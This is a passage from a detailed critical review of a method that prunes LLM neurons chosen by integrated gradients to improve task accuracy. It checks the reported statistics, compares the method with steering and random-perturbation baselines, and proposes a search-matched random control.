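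Chance in the sampling of test items explains little of these gains. In six of the eight cases, McNemar's z exceeds 2 for any combination of corrected and new errors consistent with the net gain. The exceptions are Mistral on BoolQ (a net gain of 49 questions) and Qwen on SST-2 (a net gain of 24 sentences). In these two cases, z falls below 2 only if the pruned model corrected more than 70% of the original's errors and also introduced about 275 new ones for Mistral or 60 for Qwen, which seems unlikely.

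Two of the reported SST-2 accuracies can't come from a single run on the 872 test sentences. Llama 2's is 93.54%, but 815 correct answers would give 93.46% and 816 would give 93.58%. Llama 3.1's 92.14% has the same problem. Both figures may be averages over several draws of ten examples, which would make them more trustworthy, but Ali and colleagues don't describe any averaging in the main results.

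Llama 2's starting score of 88.63% is also impossible on 872 sentences. In *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, Wang, Yang and Peng (2024) obtained the same baseline on the 1,821 sentences of the original test set. Ali and colleagues use a baseline of 88.87% in their figures, which reduces the gain from 4.91 to 4.67 points. The correction is small, but the 4.91-point gain seems to come from comparing scores on two different sets of sentences.

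### Other tasks and languages

Ali and colleagues also tested natural language inference (NLI), where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on 57 subjects. SST-5 is the sentiment task with five classes, and in Balanced COPA the model chooses which of two statements is the more plausible cause or effect of a third.

| | NLI | MMLU | SST-5 | Balanced COPA |
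|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.11 → 63.78 | 44.90 → 49.68 | not reported | 70.80 → 74.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.34 → 61.03 | 63.54 → 66.78 | 48.83 → 50.70 | 88.80 → 95.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.68 → 69.64 | 60.66 → 62.69 | 45.74 → 48.23 | 93.20 → 95.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.66 → 70.45 | 70.17 → 74.59 | 42.53 → 52.85 | 96.80 → 97.40 |

Accuracy rose in all 23 combinations of model and task, including those with BoolQ and SST-2, but the gains varied considerably. On SST-5, Qwen gained 10.32 points, while Llama 3.1 gained 1.87. Balanced COPA has only 500 test questions, so Qwen's 0.6-point gain there amounts to three questions.

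The MMLU gains are the most surprising. Ten examples can cover at most ten of the 57 subjects, so the pruning is unlikely to remove a cue tied to one subject. It would have to remove something that affects four-way multiple-choice questions in general.

For Llama 2, Ali and colleagues repeated the COPA experiment in eight other languages, each time choosing the neurons and testing the model in the same language. Accuracy rose by 6.2 points in Italian, 5.8 in Chinese, 4.0 in Indonesian, 3.0 in Vietnamese, 2.0 in Turkish, and 0.6 in both Swahili and Tamil. It did not rise in Thai, although they write that accuracy improved in every language. In Swahili, Tamil, Thai and Turkish, the unpruned model scores about 50%, the same as guessing. Pruning can't uncover an ability the model lacks, so small gains should be expected in those languages.

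### Comparison with steering and supervised fine-tuning

Steering methods change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Ali and colleagues compare pruning with three steering methods, all of which start from contrastive pairs, in which the same question appears with a right answer and with a wrong one. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) uses the pairs to select attention heads, the separate units of an attention block, and shifts their outputs. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds a fixed vector, the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers.

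The third, SADI, comes from Wang and colleagues. They average the differences between right and wrong answers and mark the K elements where the average is largest. Then they strengthen those elements in proportion to their activation on the current input:

A′ = A + δ(A ⊙ M)

Here A is the list of activations at the last token, M is a list with 1 for each marked element and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and δ is a tuned positive number. The edit multiplies each marked element by 1 + δ. The elements can be hidden states, attention heads or feed-forward neurons. In the neuron version, setting δ to −1 would switch off the marked neurons at the last token, so SADI and pruning apply the same kind of edit in opposite directions.

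| Llama 2 7B | BoolQ | SST-2 | MMLU | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.52 | 88.63 | 44.90 | 63.11 |
| ITI | 74.10 | 91.38 | 46.07 | 63.97 |
| CAA | 74.98 | 91.16 | 46.17 | 64.13 |
| SADI, hidden states | 76.25 | 92.15 | 45.66 | 59.28 |
| SADI, neurons | 70.40 | 88.69 | 46.91 | 62.97 |
| SADI, attention heads | 74.35 | 92.20 | 48.23 | 64.21 |
| Pruning | 78.12 | 93.54 | 49.68 | 63.78 |
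| Supervised fine-tuning | 88.75 | 96.70 | not available | 90.07 |

Pruning scores higher than every version of steering on BoolQ, SST-2 and MMLU, but lower than three of the five on NLI. It also uses much less data. For steering, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 examples each for BoolQ and SST-2, though they found that 150 were enough for COPA. Pruning scored higher on MMLU even though they chose which elements to steer using the same questions they tested on.

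The figures for the unchanged model, the steering methods and supervised fine-tuning are identical to those that Wang and colleagues published. Ali and colleagues evidently copied them instead of rerunning the methods, which makes the comparison with pruning less direct. This matters little on BoolQ, where both groups list 3,270 test questions, but on SST-2 pruning's 1.3-point lead over the best steering method compares accuracies on different test sets.

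On COPA, Ali and colleagues leave the steering methods' scores blank. Wang and colleagues report them for a test set of the same size, with the same 70.80% baseline. The scores range from 75.20% for CAA to 82.20% for the neuron version of SADI, so all five methods beat pruning's 74.40%. Across the eight other languages, the attention-head and neuron versions of SADI also average about 58.3%, compared with 56.2% for pruning and 53.4% for the unchanged model. Overall, pruning appears to beat steering on some tasks and lose on others, while using far fewer examples.

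Wang and colleagues also ran a control that is relevant to pruning, because it shows that at least one kind of untargeted change to Llama 2 can improve its SST-2 score by almost three points. Strengthening randomly chosen attention heads raised accuracy from 88.63% to 91.48%, compared with 92.20% for the heads that SADI selects. About four fifths of the gain on SST-2 therefore did not depend on which heads they picked. On COPA, random heads produced only a fifth of the gain.

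Supervised fine-tuning, in which Wang and colleagues updated all the weights in three passes over the training data, performs much better than pruning. Pruning closes about two fifths of the gap between the unchanged model and the fine-tuned one on BoolQ, and about three fifths on SST-2. On NLI, it closes less than one point of a 27-point gap.

Comparing pruning with other uses of the same ten labelled examples would be more informative, and the simplest use is to put them in the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that five solved examples raised Llama 2's accuracy on SST-5 from 28.24% to 53.21%. SADI added 7.2 points without the examples and 0.9 points with them. If pruning behaved the same way, much of its gain would disappear once the prompt included examples. Ali and colleagues report neither this comparison nor one with fine-tuning on the ten examples.

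### How stable the gains are

Ali and colleagues varied the number of examples for Llama 2:

| Examples | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 76.72 | 78.12 | 76.36 | 76.23 | 76.29 | 76.30 | 78.02 |
| SST-2 | 93.00 | 93.54 | 93.31 | 92.88 | 93.24 | 93.43 | 92.95 |

Five examples give most of the gain. Ten give the best result of the seven settings on both tasks, and using a hundred brings no further improvement. The main results use ten. For BoolQ, the median across the settings is 76.36%, a gain of 5.8 points, which is probably a better estimate of what a new user would get than the reported 7.6.

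They also repeated the BoolQ experiment on Llama 3.1 with five random draws of examples. Ten examples gave an average of 82.93%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, so the gain of about seven points doesn't depend on which examples were drawn. Accuracy was 82.57 ± 0.05 with 50 examples and 82.43 ± 0.02 with 100. Each of BoolQ's 3,270 questions is worth 0.03 points, so the scores of the five models pruned with 100 examples differed by a question or two. The search must have selected almost the same neurons every time. Llama 2's accuracy, by contrast, changes by 1.7 points between 50 and 100 examples, so this stability may not extend to other models.

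The choice of matrix makes a moderate difference. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 reached 82.35% when Ali and colleagues scored and pruned the gate matrix, 81.84% with the up matrix and 79.53% with the down matrix. The order is the same on SST-2. All three beat the intact model, and the gap between the gate and up matrices on BoolQ is smaller than the variation between draws of ten examples.

The share of neurons removed matters less than one might expect. These are Ali and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1:

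| Share pruned | BoolQ | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.19 | 88.87 |
| 10% | 80.80 | 89.92 |
| 15% | 81.46 | 90.12 |
| 20% | 81.28 | 91.45 |
| 25% | 80.90 | 92.14 |
| 30% | 81.00 | 92.05 |
| 35% | 82.32 | 92.10 |
| 40% | 79.12 | 90.12 |

They take the broad plateau as a sign of robustness, which it is for a practitioner, but it fits the theory less well. On BoolQ, removing the first 10% of neurons produces 5.6 of the 7.1 points gained, which fits the idea that a few very influential neurons do the harm. On SST-2, removing the same share produces only a third of the gain, and accuracy keeps rising until a quarter of the layer has been removed, which at 3,584 neurons is a lot for a mechanism that exploits one cue.

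On SST-2, the intact Llama 2 got two of the ten adaptation sentences wrong. Pruning layer 10 corrected both and lowered the error rate on the 872 test sentences from 11.13% to 6.46%, the best result for any layer. This is good evidence that a layer chosen using the ten sentences is also a good choice for new items from the same dataset.

The hardest result to explain is the highest BoolQ score, 85.25%, which came from the experiment with examples that Llama 3.1 had answered correctly. If the same ten examples guide the search, the intact model already scores ten out of ten, and every pruned version that keeps all ten answers correct ties with it. Accuracy on the adaptation set then gives no evidence that pruning helps, yet the model improved by ten points on the test set.

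Perhaps the search used other labelled examples, as the method section suggests, or the rule for breaking ties happened to favour a good layer. Removing the top-scoring neurons may also help in most layers where it does no obvious damage. This third explanation would suit Ali and colleagues best, because the gains would then come mostly from the scores and very little from the search. Test accuracies for every layer and share of neurons removed would settle which explanation is right.

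The opposite experiment used SST-2 examples that Llama 3.1 had misclassified to guide pruning, which lowered the model's accuracy from 88.87% to 87.50%. This is the only reported case in which the full method made a model worse.

### From influential neurons to harmful mechanisms

Ali and colleagues reason that switching off some of the neurons in a pathway is enough to disable it, and that integrated gradients show which neurons contribute to a decision. If disabling a pathway raises accuracy on a task, the pathway was harmful for that task. They call the neurons in such a pathway domain-specific mechanism (DSM) neurons and suppose that the model acquired them in another domain, where they were useful.

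In its strongest form, the argument is that pruning adds nothing to a model, so whatever enables the pruned Llama 3.1 to answer a net 234 more BoolQ questions correctly was already present in the intact model, and something was overriding it. A long enough search over subsets of neurons could in principle train a network by deletion alone, but one choice among 256 provides only eight bits of information, far too little to teach a task. The removed neurons were among the strongest contributors to the model's preferred answers, and removing random neurons left most scores almost unchanged. The same thing happened in four models from three developers and on six kinds of task. These results suggest that the models have abilities that a few influential but unreliable neurons suppress.

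The argument gives good reason to think that something in the pruned layer was stopping these models from giving answers they were otherwise capable of, but it doesn't establish that this was a shortcut. It could have been a constant bias towards "yes", which pruning could also remove.

A neuron's influence also does not show that it is harmful. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), models specialised for one task lost nearly all their performance on it when only 10% of neurons were pruned, starting with those most relevant to the task. Performance on unrelated tasks remained fairly stable. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* reports that a very small set of neurons is highly active across many kinds of task, and that removing them makes a model's behaviour collapse. Both papers select neurons by activation rather than by integrated gradients, so they do not contradict the BoolQ and SST-2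 results. But they make it likely that many of the most influential neurons are essential to the model.

Ali and colleagues accept this, which is why they search over layers. If pruning a layer's top-scoring neurons lowers accuracy, they take those neurons to be essential for robust reasoning, and if it raises accuracy, they take them to carry spurious correlations. The interpretation therefore depends on the search result, and only a failure to find any layer where pruning helps could have counted against the theory. The label "DSM neuron" would have independent content only if one could predict which layers contain such neurons from something other than accuracy.

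### What the experiments did not measure

In every experiment, Ali and colleagues used one task to choose which neurons to remove and tested the pruned model on the same task. Their 23 gains come from 23 separately pruned models. This shows that pruning can adapt a model to a dataset, which is useful, but they claim that pruning makes models generalize better. A BoolQ shortcut, by definition, helps to predict BoolQ's labels, so removing it should lower accuracy on BoolQ unless it had been keeping the model from using a better feature. The natural place to look for a benefit is a test set where the shortcut no longer works, such as BoolQ questions with edited passages, or product reviews for a model pruned on film reviews, but they used no such set.

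The paper also does not test the BoolQ-pruned model on SST-2 or MMLU. If the removed neurons encoded shortcuts that transfer badly in general, one pruned model should do better on several tasks at once, whereas if the pruning merely tuned the model to BoolQ, its other scores would probably stay level or fall. It would also help to know whether the searches for different tasks select the same layer, but the paper names the chosen layer only for Llama 2 on SST-2.

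Ali and colleagues don't identify a shortcut in the inputs. They don't examine which words or passages activate the removed neurons, or test whether the corrected answers are ones the model had got wrong because of a particular cue. They also don't report how often each model answers "yes" before and after pruning, which would be the quickest way to tell whether pruning removed a shortcut or changed the model's preference for one answer.

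No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026, and the paper has only one version, from July 2025. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later work. It tests a related method, NeuronLLM, on the Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 model families. NeuronLLM also applies integrated gradients to feed-forward neurons and needs even fewer examples, five per task. But it scores each neuron by its effect on the probability of the correct option relative to the three wrong ones, so a neuron that raises the probability of all four equally gets no credit.

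They also guard against lucky answers by presenting each question in three versions, with the options in a different order each time, and summing the scores. If a neuron merely favours option B, its scores cancel out across the versions. They discard neurons that rank as helpful on one example and harmful on another. The remaining neurons are classed as "good" if they support the correct answer and "bad" if they work against it. To improve a model, Li and colleagues double the activations of the good neurons and silence the bad ones.

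When the model answers a question correctly, a neuron that strongly favours the chosen answer over its rivals is a candidate for pruning in Ali and colleagues' method and for amplification in Li and colleagues' method. Li and colleagues expect accuracy to fall when they silence such neurons, but the best BoolQ result in Ali and colleagues' tables came from pruning the top-scoring neurons on correctly answered questions. The methods may conflict less than this suggests, because a ranking by the largest logit can also favour neurons that raise the logits of all answers equally. Computing both scores on the same model and BoolQ questions would show how much the two lists of neurons overlap.

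## How much of the gain comes from the search

Ali and colleagues compare one intact model with the best of about 256 pruned versions of it. The best version may score highest by luck, in which case its lead would disappear on new questions. It may also be a better model for reasons unrelated to the integrated-gradients scores, because some arbitrary changes to a language model happen to improve it. The gain would then be real, but it would not be evidence that the scores identify harmful neurons.

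### What ten examples can tell apart

If 256 people each guess the outcome of the same ten coin tosses, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, and there is a 22% chance that at least one of them does. That person will get about five right next time. Statisticians use the term "winner's curse" for this tendency of the winning score to overstate the winner's ability. The overstatement grows with the number of entrants and shrinks with the number of trials.

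The search covers 32 layers and eight shares, which makes 256 configurations. On the paper's more explicit account, each configuration is tested on ten examples, so there are only eleven possible scores, from zero to ten. The table gives the average number of configurations that would get all ten right if every configuration had the same true accuracy.

| True accuracy | Chance of ten out of ten | Average number out of 256 |
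|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | 14 |
| 82% | 14% | 35 |
| 89% | 31% | 80 |
| 92% | 43% | 111 |

On SST-2 the intact models are 88% to 89% accurate, so about 80 configurations would get a perfect score on average even if no pruning improved accuracy. The number would vary a lot with the examples drawn, because pruned versions of the same model tend to fail on the same sentences.

Ali and colleagues don't report a rule for choosing between tied configurations, and different rules could return very different models. A program that replaces its current best only when it finds a higher score returns the first configuration with a perfect score, which is probably a light pruning of an early layer. A program that also replaces it on a tie returns the last one, which is probably a heavy pruning of a late layer.

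The search tests every configuration on the same ten examples as the intact model, so any difference in score comes from the pruning and not from an easier draw. But ten examples is still very few. Pruning raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on BoolQ by 7.16 points. If we generously assume that it repaired 7.16% of the answers and broke none, ten random questions include at least one that pruning repairs only 52% of the time. In the other 48% of draws, the pruned and intact models get the same score, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the pruned one.

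Yet Llama 3.1's accuracy after pruning varied little across five random draws of ten examples. If only one configuration were good, there would be about a 4% chance that all five draws contained evidence for it. So either good configurations are common enough that the search almost always finds one, or more than ten labels guided the search.

### Which labels guided the search?

The same arithmetic applies to the puzzling 85.25% on BoolQ. The intact Llama 3.1 already answered all ten questions correctly, so a pruned version could at best tie with it. If a typical configuration keeps 90% of the intact model's correct answers, about 89 of the 256 configurations would get all ten right, and if it keeps 95%, about 153 would, so accuracy hardly narrows the choice.

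With ten misclassified examples, the search is in the opposite position, because the intact model scores zero and every corrected answer raises the score. This set gave the smallest gain on BoolQ, 4.62 points, and a loss on SST-2. One reason may be that it rewards indiscriminate change, since a model that reversed all its yes/no answers would get full marks. But if the ten examples did guide the search, the set that gave the most information about accuracy produced the worst models, and the set that gave the least produced the best one. That counts against the view that most of the gain comes from the search.

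Alternatively, a separate validation set may have guided the search, as the method section and the pseudocode indicate. The SST-2 results fit this reading, since random examples and correctly answered examples both led to 92.14%. Two searches guided by different sets of ten sentences would seldom agree to the second decimal, but two guided by the same validation set might well pick the same configurations. If the search did use a separate validation set, the method needs more than ten labels, and its data advantage over steering shrinks by an unknown amount.

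Wherever the paper gives enough detail to check, the reported configurations also do suspiciously well on the test set. For Llama 2 on SST-2, the chosen layer has the lowest test error of any layer. For Llama 3.1 on SST-2, the reported score is the highest of the seven shares listed, 0.04 points above the next best. On BoolQ, the same model's reported score is one question above the best share listed. Ten examples are too few to separate scores this close. The paper doesn't say that test accuracy influenced the choice, and a large validation set or luck could produce the same pattern.

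If all 256 configurations were exactly as accurate as the intact model and made their errors independently, the best test score among them would on average be 2.8 standard errors above that configuration's true accuracy. For Llama 3.1, that is 3.0 points on SST-2 and 2.1 points on BoolQ. The real figures would be lower than this worst case because the pruned models share most of their errors.

The two Llama models gain more than 7 points on BoolQ, far more than this kind of selection could produce. Llama 3.1's gain of 3.27 points on SST-2 is barely above the limit. Qwen's gain of 2.75 points on SST-2 and Mistral's gain of 1.51 on BoolQ are below it, so for those results it matters that the search did not use the test set.

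### The random-pruning baseline

Ali and colleagues do include a control, in which they remove random neurons instead of high-scoring ones. For Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen, it leaves accuracy almost exactly where it was. In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and task the score is identical to two decimals, and the largest change is 0.04 points. Llama 2 is less steady:

| Llama 2 7B | NLI | MMLU | SST-2 | BoolQ | Balanced COPA |
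|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.11 | 44.90 | 88.63 | 70.52 | 70.80 |
| Random pruning | 63.22 | 44.10 | 88.65 | 70.51 | 66.00 |
| Pruning by score | 63.78 | 49.68 | 93.54 | 78.12 | 74.40 |

They conclude that identifying the right neurons is essential. The baseline supports a narrower claim, that removing neurons at random doesn't help on average. But they don't say which layer they pruned at random, how many neurons they removed, or how many random sets they tried. They also don't say whether they applied the same search to random pruning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of choosing among 256 candidates.

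Random pruning appears not to have been given a search over layers and pruning shares. It reduced the number of Balanced COPA questions Llama 2 answered correctly by a net 24 out of 500. A search would normally have found a harmless configuration, though with only ten examples it could occasionally pick a bad one.

Several of the other changes are too small to come from a single run. On SST-2, Llama 3.1 gains 0.03 points, from 88.87% to 88.90%, but one more correct answer among the 872 sentences would add 0.11. Qwen gains 0.01 points on Balanced COPA, where one more correct answer would add 0.2. Either these figures are averages over several random draws, or the two scores in each comparison come from different test sets.

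Averaging makes sense for measuring what random pruning usually does. However, the average change can be zero even when some random sets gain two points and others lose two. A search would select from the sets with the largest gains, which the average does not show.

The exact zeros on MMLU are also odd because the benchmark has about 14,000 questions, and removing even 5% of a layer should change a fair number of answers. Gains and losses would have to cancel to within a single question for both Llama 3.1 and Mistral, which would be quite a coincidence. Perhaps the random prunings removed very few neurons, which would make them a weak comparison for a method that removes up to 40% of a layer.

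### Random changes that do help

Random changes to a trained model can improve it, which supports the case for a search-matched baseline. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, strengthening random attention heads raised Llama 2's SST-2 accuracy by almost three points, and several papers from 2026 find useful random changes on a much larger scale.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added a small amount of Gaussian noise to every weight of a model and measured how often this helped. They call the result the solution density:

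δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, ε for the random noise, s for the score on a task and m for the improvement required. The researchers tested 500 perturbed versions of each Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. At 0.5 billion parameters, 0% of the perturbed versions matched or beat the original on GSM8K and 8% did on Countdown. At 32 billion parameters, the shares were 64% and 60%.

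These percentages are less impressive than they sound because they were calculated with m set to zero. A perturbation that changes nothing therefore counts as a success, and noise that raised and lowered the score equally often would produce at least 50%. But the density for larger values of m also rises with model size, which is better evidence that many nearby models are improvements. Gan and Isola describe these models as a "thicket" of experts around the original weights. Most are specialists, and the perturbations that help most on one task tend to hurt on others. A blind search on BoolQ could therefore also return a model that does better on BoolQ without removing any shortcut.

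Gan and Isola generate 5,000 perturbed models, score each on 200 training examples, and combine the answers of the best 50 by vote on each test question. This method, RandOpt, raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Ali and colleagues prune, from 79.8% to 86.7% on GSM8K and from 10.8% to 63.6% on Countdown. Part of the improvement comes from better formatting. On GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 19.0 points came from answers that were already right but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems that the original model had got wrong.

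Pruning produces one model, so it should be compared with the single best perturbed model rather than with a vote of 50. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) quotes Gan and Isola's results for the single best perturbation of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It scores 67.9% on GSM8K, against 76.4% for the vote and 58.8% for the original model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it scores 48.5%, against 59.7% and 43.2%. The single model keeps about half of the vote's gain on GSM8K and about a third on MATH-500, and finding it took 5,000 candidates.

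Cendra and colleagues also ran the method with 200 candidates, which is close to the 256 in the pruning search, although they scored each candidate on 200 examples rather than ten. These are their average test accuracies for Qwen2.5 models:

| | Unchanged | Best of 200 | Best of 1,000 | Vote of 20, from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5B | 0.35 | 5.58 | 6.81 | 10.46 |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 12.20 | 14.03 | 14.60 | 36.02 |
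| Countdown, 3B | 15.54 | 16.42 | 18.89 | 50.12 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 43.80 | 44.28 | 43.99 | 47.13 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 61.49 | 65.84 | 66.13 | 72.40 |
| MATH-500, 0.5B | 30.67 | 29.47 | not reported | not reported |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 41.00 | 41.80 | 39.80 | 53.60 |

The gain from the best of 200 candidates in a blind search ranges from −1.2 to 5.2 points, with a median of 0.9. The 23 gains from pruning have a median of 3.2 points. The comparison is rough because the tasks, models and kinds of change differ, but it gives some reason to doubt that blind search alone would match pruning by score.

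Their results also show the winner's curse. In one GSM8K run, they ranked all 200 candidates by accuracy on the selection examples, then tested them all on new problems. In the lower three quarters of the ranking, candidates with higher selection scores tended to have higher test scores. Near the top, selection accuracy rose from about 80% to 88%, while test accuracy stayed at about 68%. On MATH-500, a more efficient search found candidates with higher selection scores than any found by random sampling, but they did worse than the unchanged model on the test. Since 200 examples are too few to rank the best candidates, ten are certainly too few.

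### Do the weights matter at all?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the large gains from voting and then investigated their cause, first by confining the noise to one part of the network. Adding noise to every weight raised OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding it only to the first layer's value matrix, or only to one of that layer's feed-forward input matrices (gate or up), recovered 96% to 99% of that gain.

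They then left the weights alone altogether. Each member of the ensemble was the same frozen model with its own random bias on the logits:

ℓᵢ = ℓ + σεᵢ

ℓ is the list of logits, εᵢ a list of random numbers with one entry per token, and σ sets the size of the noise. Member i uses the same εᵢ at every step and on every question, so it permanently favours some tokens and avoids others. With selection and voting as before, this raised OLMo's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in the weights. In a matched comparison on 28 pairs of model and task, the two kinds of noise gave statistically indistinguishable results on 22.

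Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from varied answers, selection and voting, and don't require special experts in the space of weights. Their figures for single models support this. On Countdown, the best single perturbation of OLMo's weights gained 11 points on the selection examples but only 2.4 on the test set. On 200 held-out questions, the selected perturbations averaged 69.7%, unselected ones 69.4% and the original model 67.7%. Selection added only 0.3 points, and the rest of the improvement came from perturbing the model at all, although 200 questions are too few to be sure of a two-point difference.

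A search that selects only for accuracy will accept a shift in label preference as readily as the removal of a shortcut. One task in the matched comparison asks the model to sort chemical reactions into ten classes, and the most common class makes up 31.9% of the test items. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 6.3% accuracy. After selection and voting, each kind of noise brought it to exactly 31.9%, the score it would get by always naming the most common class.

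Random search can find real improvements, since some of the perturbations it selects also pass a second test. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) re-scored 20 perturbed versions of each of 18 language models on GSM8K, and on average a fifth of them qualified as experts.

Gröger and colleagues' main experiment bears on pruning more directly, because BoolQ is among its 17 tasks. They trained one constant vector per layer and added it to the hidden state of every input. This raised mean accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as a standard fine-tuning method that can treat each input differently. The vectors were trained on labelled data, so they aren't a random control. But the result shows that making the same change to every input can bring out a good deal of ability that a model doesn't normally use. A large gain after pruning therefore need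 not mean that the removed neurons were responding to a misleading cue.

### A real gain and informative scores

Luck on ten examples doesn't carry over to thousands of others. If the search never used BoolQ's test questions, the winner's curse can't inflate the score on them, and Llama 3.1's net gain of 234 correct answers is far beyond chance. Selection can improve accuracy on new questions only if the selection scores carry some information about the candidates' real quality. So either the scores did here, or most candidates were good to begin with.

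That reply shows that the chosen model is better, but not that the scores were needed to find it. Suppose a tenth of all random prunings improved Llama 3.1 on BoolQ by seven points. A search with enough labelled examples would find one of them using any ranking of the neurons, even an arbitrary one. The gain would be just as real and useful, but it would give no reason to think the removed neurons were domain-specific mechanisms.

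The existing evidence suggests that the scores have some effect. Single random perturbations usually gain less than pruning, and the best BoolQ result came from examples on which accuracy could not have guided the choice. But the random perturbations were tested on different models and tasks, and the BoolQ evidence relies on an unclear description of the search, so a direct test on the same model is still needed.

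### The search-matched random control

The direct test gives random pruning exactly the same opportunities as pruning by score. For Llama 3.1 on BoolQ, it would run as follows:

1. Keep the model, the prompt, the ten labelled examples, the test set and the 256 configurations of the original search. If a separate validation set guided that search, use the same one here.
2. In every layer, put the 14,336 neurons in random order. This order takes the place of the ranking by score.
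3. Run the original search over layers and shares, removing neurons in this order, and measure each configuration's accuracy on the selection examples.
4. Choose the configuration with the highest accuracy and break ties at random. Apply the same tie-break to pruning by score.
5. Run the chosen model once on the test set.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with 99 different random orders.

If the scores carry no useful information, the model pruned by score is just one more random draw, and it should beat all 99 others only 1% of the time. More generally, if r of R random runs do at least as well as pruning by score, the p-value is

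p = (1 + r) / (1 + R)

The whole procedure should then be repeated with several new draws of ten examples, since a single draw may happen to favor one ranking. With selection on ten examples, 99 random runs need about 577,000 forward passes, or roughly 176 passes through BoolQ's test set, so anyone who can run the original experiment has enough compute for them.

The average of the random runs also shows how much of the gain comes from the search and how much from the scores. If the random runs average 76.2%, one point above the intact model, the search would account for one point of Llama 3.1's 7.16-point gain and the scores for about six. If they average 81.2%, the search would account for six points and the scores for about one. Removing random neurons only from the layer already selected using the scores (a layer-matched control) is a different test, because the random sets don't get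 their own search.

The comparison is still unfair to random pruning in one way. High-scoring neurons have large effects, so removing 20% of them changes more answers than removing a random 20%, and the search over random sets has less variety to choose from. A second version of the control should therefore allow larger random shares, up to the point where removing them changes as many answers on a set of unlabelled questions as pruning by score does. If pruning by score still does better, its advantage can't be explained by a larger disturbance to the model.

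## Changes in label preference and the wording of the prompt

Pruning neurons by score could improve accuracy more than pruning them at random for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. The removed neurons might have pushed the model towards one answer regardless of the input. Removing them would change how often the model gives that answer, and in a task with two possible answers, this alone can raise accuracy by several points.

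### How a moved threshold raises accuracy

A model answers "yes" when the margin (the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit) is above zero. Suppose some neurons together add 2 to the margin on every question. Removing them lowers every margin by 2, which has the same effect on the answers as raising the threshold from 0 to 2. The order of the questions by margin doesn't change, so the model is no better at telling questions whose correct answer is "yes" from those whose correct answer is "no".

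In an invented set of 1,000 questions, the correct answer is "yes" for 620 and "no" for 380, roughly BoolQ's proportions. The margin is between 0 and 2 on 152 of the questions, of which 40 have the correct answer "yes" and 112 have "no". Adding 2 to the "no" logit flips exactly these 152 answers.

| Correct answer | Intact: "yes" | Intact: "no" | Shifted: "yes" | Shifted: "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
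| "yes" (620) | 600 | 20 | 560 | 60 |
| "no" (380) | 228 | 152 | 116 | 264 |

Accuracy rises from 75.2% to 82.4%, almost exactly the gain that pruning gave Llama 3.1 on BoolQ. McNemar's test gives z = 5.8, so the improvement is real and would carry over to new questions. Moving the threshold alone could therefore produce the gain that Ali and colleagues report.

A constant shift does leave a trace. It can turn "yes" answers into "no" answers or the reverse, but never both at once.

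Real neurons are not perfectly constant, and later layers also use their output and may respond to it differently depending on the input. The explanation therefore needs evidence that some neurons in language models have a nearly constant output and effect.

### UniBias

In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) look for such neurons and for attention heads that behave in the same way. They multiply each neuron's fixed output vector (its column of the down matrix) by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into logits. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and they keep only the scores for the first token of each label. This technique, called the logit lens, measures the neuron's direct effect on the output but not its effect through later layers.

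The fixed vectors show a label preference even without any input. For Llama 2 7B, Zhou and colleagues added up the label scores of all neurons for which a label word ranked among the ten highest-scoring tokens. The total was higher for "positive" than for "negative", and the model also answered "positive" more often on SST-2. Both gaps were wider with "good" and "bad" as the labels. With "satisfied" and "disappointed", both measures favored "disappointed". Part of the preference therefore comes from the words themselves and has little to do with sentiment.

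To pick out individual neurons, they run the model on p unlabelled inputs from the task. Let gⱼ(k) be the neuron's score for label j on input k, let c be the number of labels, and let m be the list of the neuron's activations on the p inputs. A neuron counts as biased if it meets three criteria:

1. It is related to the labels. Its label scores have a high total: (1/p) Σₖ Σⱼ gⱼ(k) > t₁.
2. It is lopsided. Its scores differ between labels: (1/pc) Σₖ Σⱼ (gⱼ(k) − ḡ(k)) > t₂, where ḡ(k) is the average score over the labels.
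3. It is nearly constant. Its activation varies little between inputs: σ(m)/μ(m) < t₃, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

As printed, the second sum is always zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. Presumably the actual calculation uses their absolute values.

The third criterion is the most helpful for distinguishing biased neurons from useful ones. Suppose two neurons both have label scores of 0.6 for "positive" and 0.2 for "negative" per unit of activation. On five sentences, the first has activations of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, so it adds about 0.8 to the margin on each, and its ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.03. The second has activations of 0, 4, 0, 4 and 2. It has the same average but a ratio of 0.89, so it may well be responding to praise. Masking the first neuron moves the threshold by about 0.8, but masking the second could remove useful information.

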